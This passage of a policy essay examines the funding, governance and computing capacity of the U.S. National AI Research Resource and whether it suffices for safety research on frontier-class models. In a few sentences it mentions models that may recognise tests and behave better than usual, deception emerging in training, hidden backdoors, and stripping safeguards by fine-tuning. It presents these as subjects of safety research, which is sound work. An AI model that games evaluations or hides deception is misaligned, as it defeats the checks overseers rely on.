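Comparing $30 million with the $440 million a year in the Task Force's draft law exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the Task Force's budget had to cover the machines and NSF pays for most of its machines separately. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Bridges-2* describes two NSF grants, totaling just under $4 million, that keep one of the NAIRR's supercomputers running for two extra years. NSF is also spending about $457 million on a new Leadership-Class Computing Facility led by the University of Texas, which it expects to open in fiscal 2027. The facility will serve every field of science, so only part of its time will go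 to AI researchers.

Antypas's office, which pays for research computing, data systems and networks in all fields, invested about $245 million in fiscal 2024. Even if NSF had devoted all of that money to the NAIRR, it would have covered only a little over half of the annual funding the Task Force wanted.

NSF says it has committed $75 million, and NVIDIA $77 million, to the Allen Institute for AI for open models designed for scientific research. NSF's share is two and a half times the NAIRR's appropriation for 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same length of time.

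For fiscal 2027, the administration again proposed deep cuts to NSF. Its request includes $3.96 billion in ordinary discretionary funding, less than half of what Congress provided for 2026, plus $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. NSF would spend $655 million on AI, about a third less than in 2025. In the request, NSF promises to take the NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage", but the description of the AI budget gives no separate sum for the NAIRR. Congress ignored a similar proposal the year before, so the request reflects the administration's priorities but may not predict the NAIRR's eventual budget.

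### From Biden's order to a lean operations centre

The pilot began under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI had called for it. Officials at the time spoke of responsible AI and of reaching underrepresented groups. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the programme, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a lean and sustainable organisation to run it. NSF now presents the NAIRR mainly as a way to strengthen American competitiveness and speed up scientific discovery.

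Safety remained among NAIRR's aims. In April 2025 the fourth goal on Antypas's list was to advance public trust in AI. By September the goal was to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust", which names specific research subjects, but NSF reserved no share of the computing time for it. Meanwhile, the agency was cancelling grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, and researchers who lost them couldn't do much with free GPU-hours. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reported that some of the cancelled grants concerned deepfake detection.

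The pilot was due to end in January 2026. Four months earlier, NSF had invited organisations to compete to run its successor, on terms set out in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NSF, 2025). On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026), the award is worth $35 million over five years. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, had served on the Task Force.

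The new NAIRR Operations Center will:

- build and run a single national portal, based on software that the Texas centre already uses
- coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources
- connect computing with datasets, models and software
- support and train users, and organise a forum where they can give feedback
- gradually take over suitable functions from the teams that run the pilot

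Under NSF's terms, the centre can't use the award to carry out research projects, hold competitions to select new resources, or buy or operate the computers that researchers work on. Its staff can make the existing machines easier to find and use, but the supply of GPUs will still depend on NSF's other programmes, other agencies and the companies.

The centre is the nearest equivalent to the Task Force's Operating Entity, but it costs about a ninth of the $310 million the Task Force would have spent on that organisation over its first five years. It costs less partly because it has a smaller job, since NSF pays separately, at least for now, for the teams that run the pilot day to day. It may also save money because San Diego and Texas already have staff and software for running national computing services.

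NSF will review the centre's performance after two years, and continued funding depends on the agency's priorities and available money. NSF may renew the agreement for another five years. Several accounts of the award, including Granted's, call the NAIRR permanent, but these terms do not guarantee that.

### Regional hubs

The largest recent commitment of money to NAIRR-related computing is $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a separate programme that NSF announced on 4 August 2026. The hubs are partnerships of universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropies that will expand access to computing in their regions and train people to use it. NSF had discussed the idea with companies, philanthropies and academic computing centres during the pilot. The Operations Center will coordinate with the hubs and with an $83 million NSF programme for research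 data systems.

The hubs could add machines that the centre cannot buy, and states and companies could add to the federal money. The federal $100 million alone would buy about 1,700 GPUs at the price Texas A&M paid for its cluster, if the hubs spent nothing on training, staff or electricity.

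## Is it large enough for safety research on frontier-class models?

The pilot is far too small to train a frontier-class model, meaning one close in ability to the strongest available at the time. Even the Task Force's full plan could pay for only one or two such training runs a year. But a typical large allocation is enough to study the largest models that anyone can download. To look inside the models that companies keep private, researchers mainly need the companies' permission, which more GPUs wouldn't get them.

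### The pilot in 2024

In 2024, CSET estimated the combined computing capacity of the pilot's first six government-funded resources. It converted each machine's speed to half precision, the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and got a total of 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. CSET equated this with about 5,000 H100s, a figure that fits the slower version of the chip. The total equals about 3,800 of the faster version, which runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

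Most of these machines also served other sciences, so CSET separately calculated how much compute was set aside for AI projects. It multiplied the speed of each GPU or server by the hours allocated to those projects and got 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the six resources together could perform in ten days at full speed. This assumes that the hardware always runs at its peak. At a more realistic 40% of peak, researchers would have got about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate also leaves out 750,000 hours that the pilot had not assigned to a particular machine.

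CSET estimates that the allocated time might have been enough to train GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, if a single project had received all of it. Training GPT-4 would have occupied all six resources for 64 days, which works out to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times the allocation.

The Summit supercomputer supplied 87.5% of the total speed, and Oak Ridge planned to shut it down in October 2024. Without Summit, the other five resources had the combined speed of fewer than 500 H100s. In July 2026 NSF still listed Summit among the contributions and named no direct replacement. Donations and newer machines such as DeltaAI have filled part of the gap. Voltage Park's million GPU-hours amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of actual work, slightly more than the realistic figure for all the 2024 allocations. The chipmaker Cerebras offers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which on paper exceeds CSET's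 total for the whole pilot. But NSF doesn't say how many hours researchers can use it or at what precision that speed was calculated, so it's hard to say how large the pilot is now.

### What the full plan would buy

The Task Force set its capacity goal in hours on four-GPU servers, and its GPT-3 example can be used to convert that goal into FLOP. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The plan implies 2.5 million GPU-hours for a project of that size, or about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second from each GPU, compared with about eleven times as much from a well-used H100. At the plan's rate, the goal of 150 million server-hours a year would provide about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

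Calculating from the budget gives a higher figure, because newer GPUs do more work per dollar. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the plan's $375 million a year for resource providers would rent 106 million to 137 million GPU-hours, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU.

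Buying machines gives a similar estimate. At the price Texas A&M paid, the 45% of the providers' budget meant for equipment would buy about 17,000 GPUs, which would yield about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year if they all ran nonstop. These estimates are all generous because they leave no money for datasets or training materials.

For comparison, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

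| Resource | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot allocations, 2024 | 40% of peak speed | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Voltage Park's donation | 1 million H100-hours | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Congress's $30 million for 2026 | All spent on H100s at $2.74 an hour | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA and Microsoft's $44 million in cloud computing | Valued at $2.74 per H100-hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Full plan, based on server-hours | GPUs at the speed implied for GPT-3 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ a year |
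| Full plan, based on budget | H100s at $2.74 to $3.53 an hour | 1.5–2.0 × 10²⁶ a year |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | One model | Under 10²⁶ |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million H100-hours and cost $190 million to $245 million to rent. The full plan could therefore pay for one a year, or perhaps two smaller ones, but only by leaving little or nothing for other users.

The plan would also spread its GPUs among at least 18 providers, but a training run needs GPUs with fast connections between them, usually in one place. The largest award the Task Force allowed would buy about 1,500 GPUs, which would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. An existing national supercomputer would be faster but could be hard to use well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier could fuel the next generation of AI for open science* describes short test runs of a trillion-parameter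 model on Frontier, which has more than 38,000 GPUs. The runs reached 30% efficiency, partly because most AI software is written for NVIDIA's chips and Frontier uses AMD's. Training the model fully would have taken months even on the whole machine.

The final training run is also only part of a company's research spending. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. At October's rental price, that would pay for about 20 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Unless Anthropic's 2025 models were much larger than most of its 2026 ones, much of the money probably went to experiments and unreleased models. An academic team that could afford one full run would still lack the many smaller runs that companies use to learn how to do a full one.

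The gap is also growing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, including the cost of serving customers. At that rate, Anthropic spends the Task Force's annual budget for providers in three and a half days.

### What different safety projects need

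Few safety researchers need to train a frontier-class model themselves. Those who do mainly need to control what happens during training. A team might want to know whether removing texts about biological weapons from the training data keeps a model from learning about those weapons, or at what point in training a model begins to deceive. The pilot can support such experiments on small models, but the results may not hold for a model trained with a thousand times more compute.

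Researchers can fine-tune or examine an existing model with much less compute than training one would take, provided that its developer has released the parameters. Such open-weight models have become very large. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. If each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, the 32 GPUs in the smallest NVIDIA allocation have 2.56 terabytes in total. A trillion parameters at the usual two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so the model just fits, with about half a terabyte left for intermediate calculations.

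A team could do a great deal with that allocation of 23,000 GPU-hours. Running a billion tokens through the model at 40% of peak speed would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, even if the model used all its parameters for every token. At a tenth of that speed, the job would still fit. Researchers could record the model's internal activity, alter it to see how the output changes, or search for hidden backdoors.

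Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, would not fit. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter because it keeps a more precise copy of the parameters and a running record of past changes. A trillion-parameter model would then need 16 terabytes, or at least 200 GPUs. Low-rank adaptation needs less memory because it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones, which may be enough to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. Researchers can also compress the parameters to four bits each, which would let the model fit on a single server. Compression slightly changes the model, though, which matters more when studying its internal workings than when testing its answers.

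Some safety questions concern only how a closed model behaves, and researchers can study those by paying for queries. The company runs the model on its own GPUs, so researchers need credits but hardly any compute of their own. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a study with 1,000 tasks of a million tokens each would cost $10,000. OpenAI's donation of up to $1 million in credits could pay for about 100 such studies.

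Tests of this kind can show that a model will do something dangerous, but not that it never would. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. To check for that, researchers would want to examine the model's internals, but expanding the NAIRR wouldn't give them that access to a closed model. The developer has to agree, and someone has to protect the parameters from theft. Nothing in the Task Force's plan suggests that companies would trust the NAIRR's secure zone with their most valuable models.

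### Is more compute the answer?

Supporters of a larger NAIRR can point to the pilot's limits. Daniel Colson has linked the CREATE AI Act to alignment research, and Stanford HAI's general case for public compute applies to safety research as well. Writing about its own work, Anthropic says effective safety research requires "close contact with frontier AI systems", which is a reason to doubt that studies of small models are enough. Kaplan's figure also supports their case, because if many strong models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a public programme on the scale of the Task Force's plan could in principle train one.

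A frontier-scale training run would be an expensive way to help safety researchers, however. A single run would cost more than six times what Congress gave the NAIRR for 2026, and the model might be out of date by the time a university consortium finished it. The same money could support thousands of allocations the size of NVIDIA's smallest. I think the stronger argument for more compute is that it would allow medium-sized projects, such as fully fine-tuning the largest open-weight models or training many small models to see how a result changes with size.

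Others would say that modest compute is enough as long as good open-weight models exist. No prominent researcher seems to have made this claim explicitly about the NAIRR, but it follows from Musser's view that talent is scarcer than compute. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau leads, supports more research on the same machines by letting many teams take turns on one copy of a model. A researcher uses NDIF's software to write an experiment on an ordinary computer, marking which of the model's internal values to read or change. The software sends those instructions to a server that already has the model in memory, and the server runs the experiment and returns only the results. If 20 teams each loaded a trillion-parameter model separately, they would need 640 GPUs, whereas one shared copy needs 32.

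Sharing works less well when each team wants to fine-tune the whole model, because each then needs its own copy. A more basic problem is that the strongest closed models are more capable than the open ones and their developers train them differently, so a method that finds deception in an open-weight model might fail on the closed model that millions of people use. Open weights make a small NAIRR much more useful, but studying open models can't show whether a particular closed model is safe.

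*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), written by Markus Anderljung, Lennart Heim and Toby Shevlane for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a public compute fund such as the NAIRR should give researchers access to models that others have already trained, as well as to hardware. Under structured access, a developer keeps the model on its own or another trusted server and agrees with researchers on what they may do with it. Researchers might only send queries, or they might also fine-tune the model and inspect its internal activity without being able to copy it.

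Later papers explain why the depth of access matters. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access outside researchers need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems they could find with access to its internals. Neither paper is mainly about the NAIRR, but both imply that its $1 million in OpenAI credits covers only the shallowest kind of access.

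The strongest objection to relying on company access is that it depends on the company's goodwill. A developer can choose its researchers, limit their experiments or withdraw a model halfway through a study. With public GPUs and an open-weight model, researchers don't need anyone's continuing permission. The growth of open-weight models since 2022 has also weakened the original argument, because researchers can now download very large models that someone else paid to train.

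For closed models the argument still holds, and some companies have begun to respond. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. This access would be much deeper than anything the NAIRR offers, but it is meant for verifying one company's safety practices and is not open to applications from any academic. NSF could try to negotiate broader access for universities, which might cost less than buying GPUs.

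A final objection is that wider access to compute could speed up AI capabilities as much as safety. This, too, is mostly an inference from arguments about other things. backslashN worries that if strong models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, people could soon build dangerous ones on unmonitored computers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on pacing frontier development. Someone who shares these concerns might hesitate to support a programme whose first goal, on NSF's list, is to accelerate AI. Without a share reserved for safety, much of any added compute would go to other work, including research that makes AI more capable.

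The NAIRR's small size makes this less worrying. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With a world supply of around 20 million H100-equivalents, that is two to three million, more than a hundred times the 17,000 GPUs the full plan might have bought. NAIRR users are also easier to monitor than most because they have to describe their project when they apply. The NAIRR Task Force wanted a public register of every project's team, data, questions and methods, and its draft law would have required quarterly updates. A small project could still discover a more efficient way to train models, which companies could then use at a far larger scale. Reserving some compute for safety research would reduce that risk without making the NAIRR smaller.
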